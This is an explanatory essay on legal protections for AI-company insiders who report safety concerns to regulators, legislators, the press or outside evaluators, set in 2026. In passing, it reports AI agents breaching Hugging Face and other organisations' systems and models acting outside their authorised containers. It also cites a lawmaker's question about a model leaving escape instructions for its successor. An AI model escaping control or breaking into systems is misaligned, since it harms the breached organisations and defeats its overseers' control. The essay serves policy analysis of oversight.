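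The OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that the gap is a practical problem. SB 53 did not cover the breach, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). On 18 November, California published recommendations for new AI safety legislation, which are not yet law. They include ongoing oversight of developers and ways to respond to emergencies, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

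The EU has roughly the opposite problem. Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models, and can ask the provider to reduce a serious and substantiated risk without first finding a breach. But the Directive protects only people who report breaches. An employee who reports a danger and can't point to any duty the company has neglected may therefore be unprotected by the Directive, even if officials could act on the information. National law can fill this gap. France's, for example, also protects reports of a threat to the general interest. The AI Act's safety duties are broad enough that this problem should be rarer than the Californian one.

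Staff in the United States can often get around the gap by finding a promise the company has broken. The SEC is interested in false statements to investors, the FTC in false statements to consumers, and California's Attorney General in breaches of the company's published framework. This gives companies a reason to promise less. SB 53 limits that by requiring large developers to publish a framework, but the developers decide most of what goes into it.

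A better remedy would be to let one authority demand records whenever an insider makes a specific, reasonable report of serious danger. This is a much smaller power than stopping a release, and it would let officials read files that the insider can't open. Companies would object that competitors or disgruntled staff could trigger searches of their secrets. Requiring reports to include checkable details and keeping the records confidential would answer much of that objection.

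### The engineer's report in California

Suppose the engineer with the suspicious log works for a large developer in California. She has used the internal channel, and she learned from the first monthly update only that the matter was under review.

1. She chooses the Attorney General over the Office of Emergency Services. Her evidence shows no harm, so the event is probably not a critical safety incident, and the portal would ask her to explain why it was.
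2. She reads the company's published framework. If the company promises there to isolate models under test and keep complete logs, she can report a suspected violation, which the Attorney General has power to pursue. Section 1102.5 would then protect her whether or not she counts as safety staff.
3. She calls the hotline. She describes the entries and the gap, names the missing records and says who holds them.
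4. An official reviews the call and decides whether to refer it. If the case stays with the Attorney General, lawyers can investigate the suspected violation and seek the records.
5. If the framework contains no relevant promise, the official may pass the report to another agency or simply file it.

She may never learn which of these happened. The company must update her monthly on her internal report, but the state only has to count her report to it in a yearly total, and only if someone reviews it. So she should keep the internal report open and ask the Attorney General's office at the start whether it will confirm receipt.

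### The engineer's report in the EU

Suppose instead that she works in Dublin, on an Irish contract, for a company that sells an advanced general-purpose model in the EU.

1. She opens the AI Office's whistleblower tool and reports a suspected failure of cybersecurity, attaching her notes. She should not attach records that she had no permission to copy.
2. She says whether the model under test is a version of one already on sale. If it is a new model that the company has used only internally, the AI Office may not have jurisdiction.
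3. An official reads the report and uses the inbox to ask, for example, how often such gaps occur. She replies without giving her name.
4. If the answers are convincing, the AI Office can require the company to produce the missing records. A request for the logs of one machine on one night could identify her to her manager, so she should ask officials to request a wider set.
5. She checks the inbox for progress. The AI Office has published no date by which it must tell her anything.

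If her concern instead involved an AI system under Irish supervision, she would report to an Irish authority and the Directive's deadlines would apply. For a report made on 11 January 2027, the authority would have to acknowledge it by 18 January and give feedback by about mid-April, or mid-July if the longer period were justified.

An engineer in San Francisco whose company sells the same model in Europe could probably use the AI Office's reporting tool too, since she has a professional connection to the provider. But the Directive would not cover her American contract, and the AI Office is not on SB 53's list of recipients, so her only real protection would be anonymity.

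## Reporting to legislators

If a reported danger is lawful, a regulator may have nothing to enforce, but a legislator can still take an interest. A congressional committee can demand a company's records, question its executives in public and publish what it learns, and Congress can write the rule that the regulator lacks. However, a committee can't fine a company, order it to stop a test or reinstate a dismissed employee, and nobody in Congress has to answer a tip.

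Most legislators can't use even these powers on their own. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that members of the minority party cannot convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena, which is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. If a company defies a subpoena, the committee usually has to go to court itself or persuade the full chamber to vote for contempt and the Justice Department to prosecute.

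### Which laws cover a report to a legislator

Federal civil servants have a statutory right to give information to Congress. Private-sector staff have no general equivalent and depend on whichever law covers their industry or the subject of their disclosure.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act names "any Member of Congress or any committee of Congress" among its protected recipients, and the bill before the U.S. Congress uses the same words. A tip to a single member would qualify, even if no one has opened an investigation. The bill would also protect people who testify or assist in an investigation by Congress. But the bill covers only a "lawful act", so an employee who broke the law to get her evidence might lose its protection.

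Sarbanes-Oxley is already in force, but it covers only certain kinds of fraud and breaches of SEC rules, mainly at publicly traded companies. Anthropic is now publicly traded, as International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* mentions in passing. For the act to protect an Anthropic employee who went to a senator, she would need to tie her safety concern to a false statement to investors or another breach the act covers, as with a tip to the SEC.

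SB 53 protects disclosures to "a federal authority" but doesn't define the term. A congressional committee with subpoena power probably qualifies. An individual member is less likely to, since "authority" usually means a body that can act on the information it receives. The law does not list California legislators as recipients.

Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, protects people who give information to, or testify before, a "public body conducting an investigation, hearing, or inquiry". That should include a state senate committee and probably a city council, but the protection applies only once the body has begun an inquiry, and only if the information shows a violation. So a safety employee who tells a state committee about a lawful catastrophic risk appears to have no protection under either law. She could instead call the Attorney General's hotline, since the Attorney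 General may pass reports to the Legislature.

New York's section 740 is the clearest statute on reporting to legislators. It covers reports to Congress, state legislatures and elected local bodies such as city councils. Before making a disclosure, the employee must normally try to tell her supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem, unless there is imminent and serious danger or she reasonably expects the company to destroy evidence. This notice rule apparently doesn't apply to testimony before a body that is already investigating.

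The table shows who may receive a report. Each law also limits what the report may be about.

| Law | Member of Congress | Committee of Congress | State legislators | City council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Federal AI bill | Yes | Yes | Not named | Not named |
| California, SB 53 | Unclear | Probably | Not named | Not named |
| California, section 1102.5 | Unclear | If it is holding an inquiry | If they are holding an inquiry | Probably, if it is holding an inquiry |
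| New York, section 740 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In Britain, MPs are prescribed persons, but only for subjects that another body on the government's list covers. A worker could tell an MP about a danger to health and safety, for example. No AI regulator is on the list, so a warning about a dangerous model would have to fit one of the existing subjects.

### Tips, interviews and testimony

Employees can give information to Congress in several ways, and their secrecy duties differ in each.

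| Form | Who starts it | Who hears it | Effect on secrecy duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private tip | The employee | A member or their staff | None. She needs a law that protects the tip |
| Staff interview | A committee | Committee staff, usually with a transcript | None, because she could refuse |
| Voluntary testimony | A committee, by invitation | Usually everyone, including her employer | None, because she could refuse |
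| Testimony under subpoena | A committee, by legal order | Everyone, or the committee in closed session | Her legal duty to answer generally overrides a contract with her employer |

A company that tried to enforce a confidentiality agreement against a private tip to a legislator might well lose, because courts are often reluctant to let contracts keep evidence of wrongdoing from the government. Courts have less reason to protect a tip about a danger that breaks no law. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets also covers confidential reports only if they concern suspected lawbreaking.

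*Democrats Win Big* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, describes the transcribed interview, the usual form of staff interview. The witness answers a committee's questions behind closed doors while a court reporter records the exchange. Taking part is voluntary. No judge is present to settle disputes, and the briefing warns that statements in these interviews have led to referrals to federal authorities. Knowingly lying to a committee's investigators is a crime, but an honest mistake is not. An employee with an unverified concern should therefore say plainly which parts she saw and which she inferred.

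A willing witness sometimes asks the committee to subpoena her, because only a subpoena changes her secrecy duties. Lawyers call this a "friendly subpoena". If her former employer later sues her for breach of contract, she can truthfully say that she had no choice but to testify. A member of the minority party can't offer her a subpoena.

### Constitutional and criminal law

The First Amendment right to petition the government covers letters to legislators, but it restrains only the government, so a private company does not violate it by dismissing an employee for writing to Congress. The right is more useful to an employee whose company sues her over the letter, though it isn't a complete defence. In *McDonald v. Smith* (1985), which concerned letters to President Reagan about a candidate for federal prosecutor, the Supreme Court held that petitioners can still be liable for libel.

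The Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress and their aides from lawsuits and prosecution over legislative acts. If a senator read an AI company's secrets aloud at a hearing, the company could not sue the senator. But the clause doesn't protect the person who supplied the secrets. In the 1990s Merrell Williams, a paralegal, copied thousands of pages of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson's internal documents, and copies reached a House subcommittee. The company sued Williams in Kentucky and, for that lawsuit, subpoenaed two of the subcommittee's members for the papers. A federal appeals court blocked the subpoenas in 1995.

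Federal criminal law forbids people to obstruct a congressional investigation corruptly or by threats, or to intimidate a witness to stop them testifying. A manager who told an engineer that she would lose her job if she answered a committee's questions could be committing a crime. Dismissing her afterwards is harder to prosecute. It is a crime to retaliate against someone's livelihood for giving truthful information about a possible federal offence, but only if they gave it to a law enforcement officer. Prosecutors decide whether to bring any of these charges, so these laws don't give the employee a claim of her own.

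The House's Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, created in 2019, trains House offices to deal with whistleblowers, for example in how to protect their identities. It does not take complaints itself. An insider should ask a member's staff whether they have had this training, because a staffer who carelessly forwards her email to the company for comment could expose her.

### Blake Lemoine and the senator's office

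In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became famous for claiming that the company's chatbot, LaMDA, was sentient. His approach to Congress got less attention. The New York Times reported that, by his own account, he had given documents to a US senator's office the day before Google suspended him. He said they were evidence of religious discrimination by Google and its technology. Google said it suspended him for breaking its confidentiality policy, and it dismissed him in July. It also said its ethicists and engineers had reviewed his claim about LaMDA and found that the evidence did not support it.

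His less famous claim, of religious discrimination, had a better chance of legal protection than his claim that the chatbot was sentient. Religious discrimination can be illegal, but no law forbids a company to build a sentient chatbot, and sentience is not in itself a danger to the public. Even so, section 1102.5 might not have protected him, because the senator's office does not appear to have been conducting an inquiry. Google could also cite the chatbot transcripts he had shared outside the company as a separate reason to dismiss him. The senator's office does not seem to have taken any public action.

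### Insiders' testimony in Washington and New York

On 17 September 2024 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard four insiders: William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher; Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google; and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta. All four had already left the companies they described, so they could not lose their jobs there for testifying.

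Saunders told the senators that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models. Outsiders had not confirmed this. OpenAI's access records from the time could probably have settled it, but the subcommittee doesn't seem to have obtained them. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced eight months later, would protect reports of this kind of lapse. One of its sponsors was Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican. The hearing probably helped the bill, though senators were already interested. In August 2024, Grassley had written to OpenAI about its secrecy agreements after obtaining a copy of a letter from whistleblowers to the SEC (Grassley 2024).

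The New York City Council held a much larger hearing on 5 October 2026, which ran for nearly ten hours, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX to testify at NYC Council meeting on AI safety*. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, testified at the request of the council's speaker, Julie Menin. He said it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control" of AI on the current path, and that companies did not know how to stop models from developing their own goals. He also predicted that something like the July breach of Hugging Face would probably happen again with much more capable models, according to The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower*.

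These were mostly forecasts. Section 740 covers testimony to the council by staff whose jobs fall under New York law, but it probably would not protect a current employee who repeated such a general prediction.

Menin also invited current and former staff to come forward "either on the record or confidentially" (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). She has sponsored a bill that would give whistleblowers part of any fines or penalties the city recovers from AI companies after their reports (The Business Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*).

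OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to appear after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. But a company that chooses its own witness can send someone who doesn't know the answer. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that when council members asked about researchers OpenAI had fired, its representative, Morgan Dwyer, said she had not been involved and did not know whether they had lost their jobs for sharing information.

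SpaceX's AI unit did not attend, although Menin had sent it a subpoena, her first as speaker. After she threatened to ask a state judge to enforce it, the company testified by video on 16 October. Devin Kim, a former employee, had told the committee that the company considered "tasteful nudes" acceptable. The company's representative said the business focused on safety and avoided questions about Kim's dismissal. According to EFE's *Nueva York considera «inaceptables» las explicaciones de SpaceX sobre los riesgos de su IA*, Menin said she had checked that Grok, the company's chatbot, could produce sexualised images with her face within seconds.

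That test supports the broader complaint about sexualised images, although it can't show what Kim's managers had approved. The test was possible only because Grok is public, so no council member could have tested Coxon's claims about unreleased models in the same way.

### Representative Casar's letters

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has tried to get information from AI companies without a subpoena. On 10 August 2026, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems, he led letters to both companies and a request to the Speaker of the House for public hearings with their chief executives. The letters to the companies contained 23 questions, including one about whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints.

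Both companies answered in part. OpenAI mostly referred Casar to material it had already published, including a conference talk, a blog post and the outside assessments by METR and Redwood Research. On 2 September he complained that neither company had released the logs he had asked for, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). He also said that Anthropic had not told him how many times in the past year its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised containers.

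On 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to OpenAI again, this time about its dismissal of three safety researchers. The company attributes the dismissals to the researchers' handling of sensitive information. According to Constantin, the lawmakers asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, including staff who had talked to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, and to keep the company's most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place.

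The lawmakers set a deadline of 13 November for their 11 sets of questions. OpenAI had no legal duty to reply and doesn't appear to have published an answer by early December, though it may have replied privately.

Casar's letters show how much an insider can add. In August he could ask only about what was already public, which did not include the two employees' earlier warnings to executives. If one of those employees had told his office, he could have asked for the emails by date and made it much harder for OpenAI to leave them out of its reply. Stephen Kohn, the lawyer for the whistleblowers who complained about OpenAI in 2024, pointed to another limit when he called senators' requests to the company "not sufficient" to undo the chilling effect on its staff, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*.

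### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take over the power to subpoena on 3 January (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Casar sits on the House Oversight Committee, whose current rules let the chair follow a voluntary letter with a subpoena after only consulting the senior member of the other party (The National Law Review, *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections*). If the chair chooses to pursue them, OpenAI may therefore be legally required to answer the questions it could ignore in November.

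Robert Garcia, the expected chair of the House Oversight Committee, has made corruption in the Trump administration his first priority, so the committee may not take up AI. Other committees have shown more interest. The National Law Review's *Business Planning Regarding the Coming Congressional Investigations in 2027* reports that Maggie Hassan, the expected chair of the Senate Homeland Security committee, has advertised for investigators and for an adviser on AI security and safety. Zoe Lofgren, who wants to chair the House science committee, has promised to focus on "responsible regulations for AI".

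A select committee on AI would give insiders one obvious place to go. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming chairs are lobbying against the idea to protect their committees' jurisdiction. House members of both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents. Insiders may find it a knowledgeable audience, but a caucus is an informal group without subpoena power, so it can't compel a company to produce a log.

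Some Republicans have used the powers they hold until January. In September, Senator Hawley told OpenAI that a subcommittee he chairs was investigating the Hugging Face breach, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

### Do legislators leak, dramatise and take sides?

Critics of disclosure to legislators have some good evidence that confidential information gets out. On 1 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, answered House members' questions behind closed doors for nearly 12 hours. The same day, lawmakers told reporters much of what he had said, including details of a personal relationship, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Huang was the subject of the inquiry and the committees planned to publish a transcript, so this doesn't show that lawmakers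 would expose a confidential source. But an AI company could reasonably fear that they would reveal its technical secrets, especially since the Speech or Debate Clause leaves it no remedy against a member who does so at a hearing.

Hearings also favour the most alarming claims. Coxon's forecast of extinction made headlines around the world, but the council could do little to check it. Saunders's statement about weak security at OpenAI was far more useful, because it concerned a past period at one company and records that an investigator could inspect. A legislator who wants to know whether a concern is real should probably hear it first in a staff interview.

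The charge of partisanship is partly fair. Only Democrats signed Casar's October letter. After Coxon resigned, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, shared posts questioning whether he was coordinating with nonprofits that donate to liberal causes. Coxon says the decision to leave was his own. An insider who testifies can become associated with one party, which gives the other a reason to ignore the evidence. But AI is less partisan than many subjects. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the whistleblower bill in the Senate. In August the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee jointly asked OpenAI for a briefing, according to MLex's *US Congress calls on OpenAI to explain AI security incident* (2026).

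The best reply to these complaints is that no federal agency yet has the job of overseeing AI safety. The accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary, and lawmakers have not agreed on the core of a federal AI law, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Only legislators can give an agency that mandate, and they need to know what insiders have seen to write it well.

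There is a strong argument for letting legislators hear about lawful dangers, including forecasts. A forecast that gives a regulator nothing to enforce may be what a legislator needs, since new laws are meant to prevent future harm. The argument is much weaker for suspected violations, because the SEC, California's Attorney General and the EU AI Office can already act on some of them and are less likely to publicise them. It is also stronger for disclosure to Congress than for public testimony. Disclosure can be slow to produce results. The whistleblower bill is still pending more than two years after the 2024 hearing.

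On balance, the federal bill is right to protect reports to any member of Congress. Protecting only reports to committee chairs would leave insiders dependent on whichever party held power. State legislators have passed nearly all the AI safety laws so far, so states should extend the same protection to reports made to them.

### The engineer's next step

Suppose the engineer in California has reported the suspicious log through the company's internal channel and the Attorney General's hotline, and a month later she has heard nothing useful from either. A congressional committee could subpoena the missing records without first finding that the company had broken a law.

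But her legal position is weak. The federal bill isn't law. SB 53 may not cover her concern, and it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as "a federal authority" under it. If the gap breaches the company's published framework, section 1102.5 is a firmer basis for protection, particularly if a committee is already investigating. She should see a lawyer before she writes to anyone in Congress.

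She should then approach the staff of a committee that is already looking into model escapes, preferably one whose chair has shown an interest. Before she sends any details, she should ask how they would protect her name. She would be safer describing the gap and listing the records that would explain it than sending the log. If the committee wants more, she can ask for a subpoena. Unless the connection is still open, she loses little by waiting until January to approach a member whose party will then control the committees.

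## Telling the public, journalists or outside safety researchers

An employee whose reports to her company, a regulator and a legislator have changed nothing may consider going public. In the United States, a private-sector employee who does so usually has no whistleblower protection. In the EU and the United Kingdom, she is protected only if she meets extra conditions.

Legislators are stricter about public disclosure because it is irreversible. A false accusation may reach the public before anyone has checked it, and competitors and thieves can read any secrets that are published. These are strong reasons for caution about publishing documents or accusing named people, but they apply much less to publishing a general opinion.

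### The conditions for going public

Under Article 15 of the EU Whistleblower Directive, an employee who goes public keeps her protection if she first reported to an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time, normally within three months. She may go public without reporting first if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage. She may also do so if she has reasonable grounds to believe that a report to the authority would bring retaliation or would be unlikely to work, for example because someone may destroy the evidence.

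The Directive's provision for risks of irreversible damage suits some AI concerns well, since nobody can retrieve stolen model weights. Its time limit works poorly for AI because the three-month deadline doesn't bind the EU AI Office. Someone who reports a problem with one of the most powerful models therefore can't be sure how long she must wait before going public. Even in an emergency, the disclosure must still concern a breach of the law.

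The European Court of Human Rights has been more flexible about lawful conduct. In the case of Raphaël Halet, who gave a journalist tax returns of his firm's clients, the Grand Chamber accepted that reporting internally would have been pointless because the tax arrangements were legal and the firm's normal business. An AI employee in Europe could make a similar argument about a dangerous but lawful model.

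Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 has two sets of conditions for telling the press or the public. Under section 43G, the worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must act reasonably in all the circumstances. She must also have already told her employer or a prescribed person, have good reason to fear punishment if she does, or, where no regulator covers the subject, have good reason to fear that her employer will hide the evidence. Section 43H does not require any of these last three conditions if the failure is "exceptionally serious". A model escaping its developer's control might well qualify, but the worker would still need to believe that it had probably happened or was likely to.

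In the United States, neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists the press or the public as a recipient of protected disclosures. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, find the bill "entirely silent" on going public. Courts are unlikely to extend protection to these disclosures. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not protect two auditors who had told a Seattle newspaper about weak computer controls at Boeing. The federal AI bill's list of recipients is very similar to the one in Sarbanes-Oxley.

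Gitau and colleagues call protection for direct public disclosure unprecedented in the United States, which is broadly right for private companies. But a federal statute protects disclosures by federal civil servants to anyone, with exceptions for certain secrets. The leading case is *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015). In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration warned its air marshals of a possible hijacking plot, then cancelled their overnight missions from Las Vegas to save money on hotels. Robert MacLean, one of the marshals, complained to a supervisor and to the inspector general's office, where an agent told him nothing could be done. He then told a reporter. Members of Congress protested, and the agency reversed its decision within 24 hours.

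The agency dismissed MacLean in 2006 after discovering that he was the source. The Supreme Court ruled for him by seven votes to two. The statute does not protect disclosures "specifically prohibited by law", but the Court held that this exclusion did not apply because the secrecy rule he had broken was only an agency regulation. A government scientist who tests AI models could rely on the same ruling, but an engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic could not. Even the scientist's claim might fail, because a federal law makes it a crime for officials to reveal companies' trade secrets.

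Gitau and colleagues want Congress to protect private AI staff who go public if official channels have failed, if the danger is imminent and serious, or if reporting through those channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment. Classified information would stay excluded. Their proposal is close to Article 15 but would also cover dangers that involve no breach of law.

### Opinions and information

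An employee needs legal protection much more for publishing a log file than for predicting that AI may escape human control within ten years. Anyone who follows the industry could make that prediction, so it reveals no secret and her employer would struggle to sue her over it. The log belongs to the company, and publishing it may show a thief where the company's monitoring fails.

Most whistleblower laws would not cover the forecast, and an American company can usually dismiss an employee for an opinion it dislikes. California offers some protection. Sections 1101 and 1102 of its Labor Code forbid employers to control their employees' political activities, which the state's Supreme Court has read to include supporting a cause. An employee who publicly called for a law to slow AI development would therefore have a decent argument, and a stronger one than an employee who called her managers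 reckless.

The hardest cases lie between these two. For example, an employee might write that her managers postponed a monitoring fix to meet a launch date. She would be revealing a confidential fact without publishing a document, and that fact would be more useful to the public than a forecast.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Self-improving superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human abilities and builds its own successors.

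*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the researcher criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they trust no competitor to act as responsibly. He also wrote that people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior people sound calmer in the press than in private.

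Coxon called incidents such as the breach of Hugging Face "warning shots" that made a deal between American companies more realistic, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?* But he doubted that the world was on track to prevent a global race, and thought preventing one might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. METR's report on the breach had helped change his mind. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint from The Wall Street Journal, quotes him as calling it a "holy s—" moment.

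He did not accuse Anthropic of any specific wrongdoing. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) stresses that he never called either company's safety work fake, only inadequate given the pressure on it. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared it would. The press called him a whistleblower, but he had published a forecast, a judgement of character and a report of what his colleagues believed. Whistleblower laws would have given him little or no protection if he had stayed at Anthropic.

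Three colleagues supported him in public, and all of them still worked at Anthropic:

- Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was "correct" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, meaning making it reliably act as people intend, and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He added that the risk from present models was low.
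- Samuel Marks, who leads its cognitive oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".
- Joe Benton, a safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

Hubinger agreed with Coxon less than it seemed. Coxon wrote about the period up to the end of this decade, while Hubinger wrote about the next ten years, which is more than twice as long. Hubinger also defended Anthropic's effort, whereas Coxon had called the company irresponsible.

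An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had "always been transparent" about AI's benefits and "unprecedented risks", and that its safeguards were among the strongest in the industry. International Business Times Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* also reports that the spokesperson wanted companies to work together "to pace how we release powerful models". The company did not dispute what its staff had said about their own beliefs or directly answer the charge that it was acting irresponsibly.

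### How lawmakers reacted

The post had more than 115 million views by the next day. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* describes a broader political reaction than after earlier warnings from AI staff. Democrats led it, with Senators Patty Murray, Chris Murphy and Mark Kelly calling for new rules. Bernie Sanders, an independent, renewed his call for a pause. Among Republicans, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked the Speaker for a special session on AI. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote separately to OpenAI about its runaway agents. In Britain, Darren Jones, a former Treasury minister, called for an international treaty.

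Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, suggested that companies might use such warnings as marketing before selling shares to the public, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Anthropic araştırmacısı*. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at the time. This motive seems unlikely for Coxon, who left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, although he still held equity in OpenAI. It is harder to rule out for colleagues who stayed, but an executive's statement that the company has no plan to control its future product is unlikely to attract investors.

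### Which of his claims could be checked

| Claim | Kind of claim | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| People building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Fact about colleagues | Partly. Three colleagues confirmed the fear, though Hubinger's estimate covered a longer period. An anonymous staff survey could show how common it is |
| Senior people sound calmer in public than in private | Observation | Only with private messages or witnesses |
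| OpenAI's staff have not taken in the stakes | Judgement | Barely |
| Models know when people are testing them | Observation | Yes, by testing them |
| The companies are pursuing self-improving AI | Fact | Yes. Both discuss it openly |
| Competition will make companies cut corners on safety | Forecast | Not yet. He had seen no example at Anthropic |
| AI could be out of control by the end of 2027 | Forecast | Only by waiting |

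His best-supported claim was about what his colleagues believe, which is only modest evidence about the danger itself, because people who worry about AI are more likely to join a company known for safety. People outside these companies worry too. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI at 5%. But the question set no time limit, so that figure is much less alarming than Hubinger's.

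Coxon could have given investigators more to work with by naming a decision, a date or a test result, but he would have risked a lawsuit. He may also have had no such details to report, since he had not seen anyone cut corners at Anthropic.

### Outside safety organisations

METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI under control, can judge a technical claim better than most officials. But they are not employers, authorities or the press, and none of the American laws or bills for AI staff names them as recipients of disclosures.

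The EU Whistleblower Directive covers reports to the employer, reports to an authority and disclosures that make information public. A private conversation with an outside safety research group such as METR falls into none of these categories, unless the company has hired the group to run its internal reporting channel. So an employee in Dublin who privately consults an outside expert may have less protection than one who meets the conditions of Article 15 and tells a newspaper.

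British law handles this better. It treats a disclosure to an outsider as a disclosure to the employer if the worker follows a procedure that the employer has authorised. Without such a procedure, the worker must meet the conditions for wider disclosure. But a tribunal must consider who received the information, and it would probably view a disclosure to a specialist bound to secrecy more favourably than one to a journalist.

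American staff therefore depend mostly on their company's permission. That permission should specify how they may communicate as well as with whom. One of the three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI says the company had authorised him to speak to Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, but OpenAI says it had not approved using the messaging app Signal. Tomek Korbak, another of the three, says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties.

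An employee who only wants to know whether her worry makes sense can consult independent experts anonymously through Third Opinion, a service run by the AI Whistleblower Initiative. She still has to phrase her question so that it reveals nothing confidential, which may be hard if the concern is about a new design.

### What the access deals allow

OpenAI and Anthropic both reported arrangements with outside evaluators in October 2026. The table adds METR's earlier investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

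| Arrangement | Who had access | What they could see | What they could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, breach investigation, reported in August | Two METR staff and Greenblatt, for six days | The agents' behaviour, mostly from 7 to 13 July | A detailed report, with a statement about redactions |
| OpenAI, monitoring pilot, 21 July to 11 August | One researcher each from METR and Redwood, with an escort | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary. OpenAI could remove passages, and the evaluators could not disclose what it had removed |
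| Anthropic and METR, announced 15 October | Six METR staff, with company laptops and offices | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see | Their own findings, with no company veto. They may publicly question redactions |
| Anthropic and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | SecureBio, for a narrow review | Material for one chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |

Anthropic's agreement with METR gives outsiders much more freedom than OpenAI's pilot did. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists three subjects that remain off limits: customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. An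 employee who does so is harder to accuse of a leak, because she can show that she followed company policy. But she gains no new right to sue if Anthropic punishes her for what she said.

The terms of OpenAI's pilot gave staff less chance to speak freely. Escorts accompanied the evaluators, who used devices that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received the full 61-page report. METR and Redwood expect greater transparency in future evaluations. The day before Anthropic announced its deal, METR proposed that all developers allow private interviews with staff. Those interviews would help insiders more than any other term on METR's list.

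The exclusion of model architecture matters most for safety. The three dismissed researchers had pressed OpenAI not to adopt designs that let models reason without writing their thoughts down. Under Anthropic's terms, an employee with the same concern might be unable to explain it to METR. Anthropic has a reason for the exclusion, since a design can be worth billions to a competitor and outsiders have security problems too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information.

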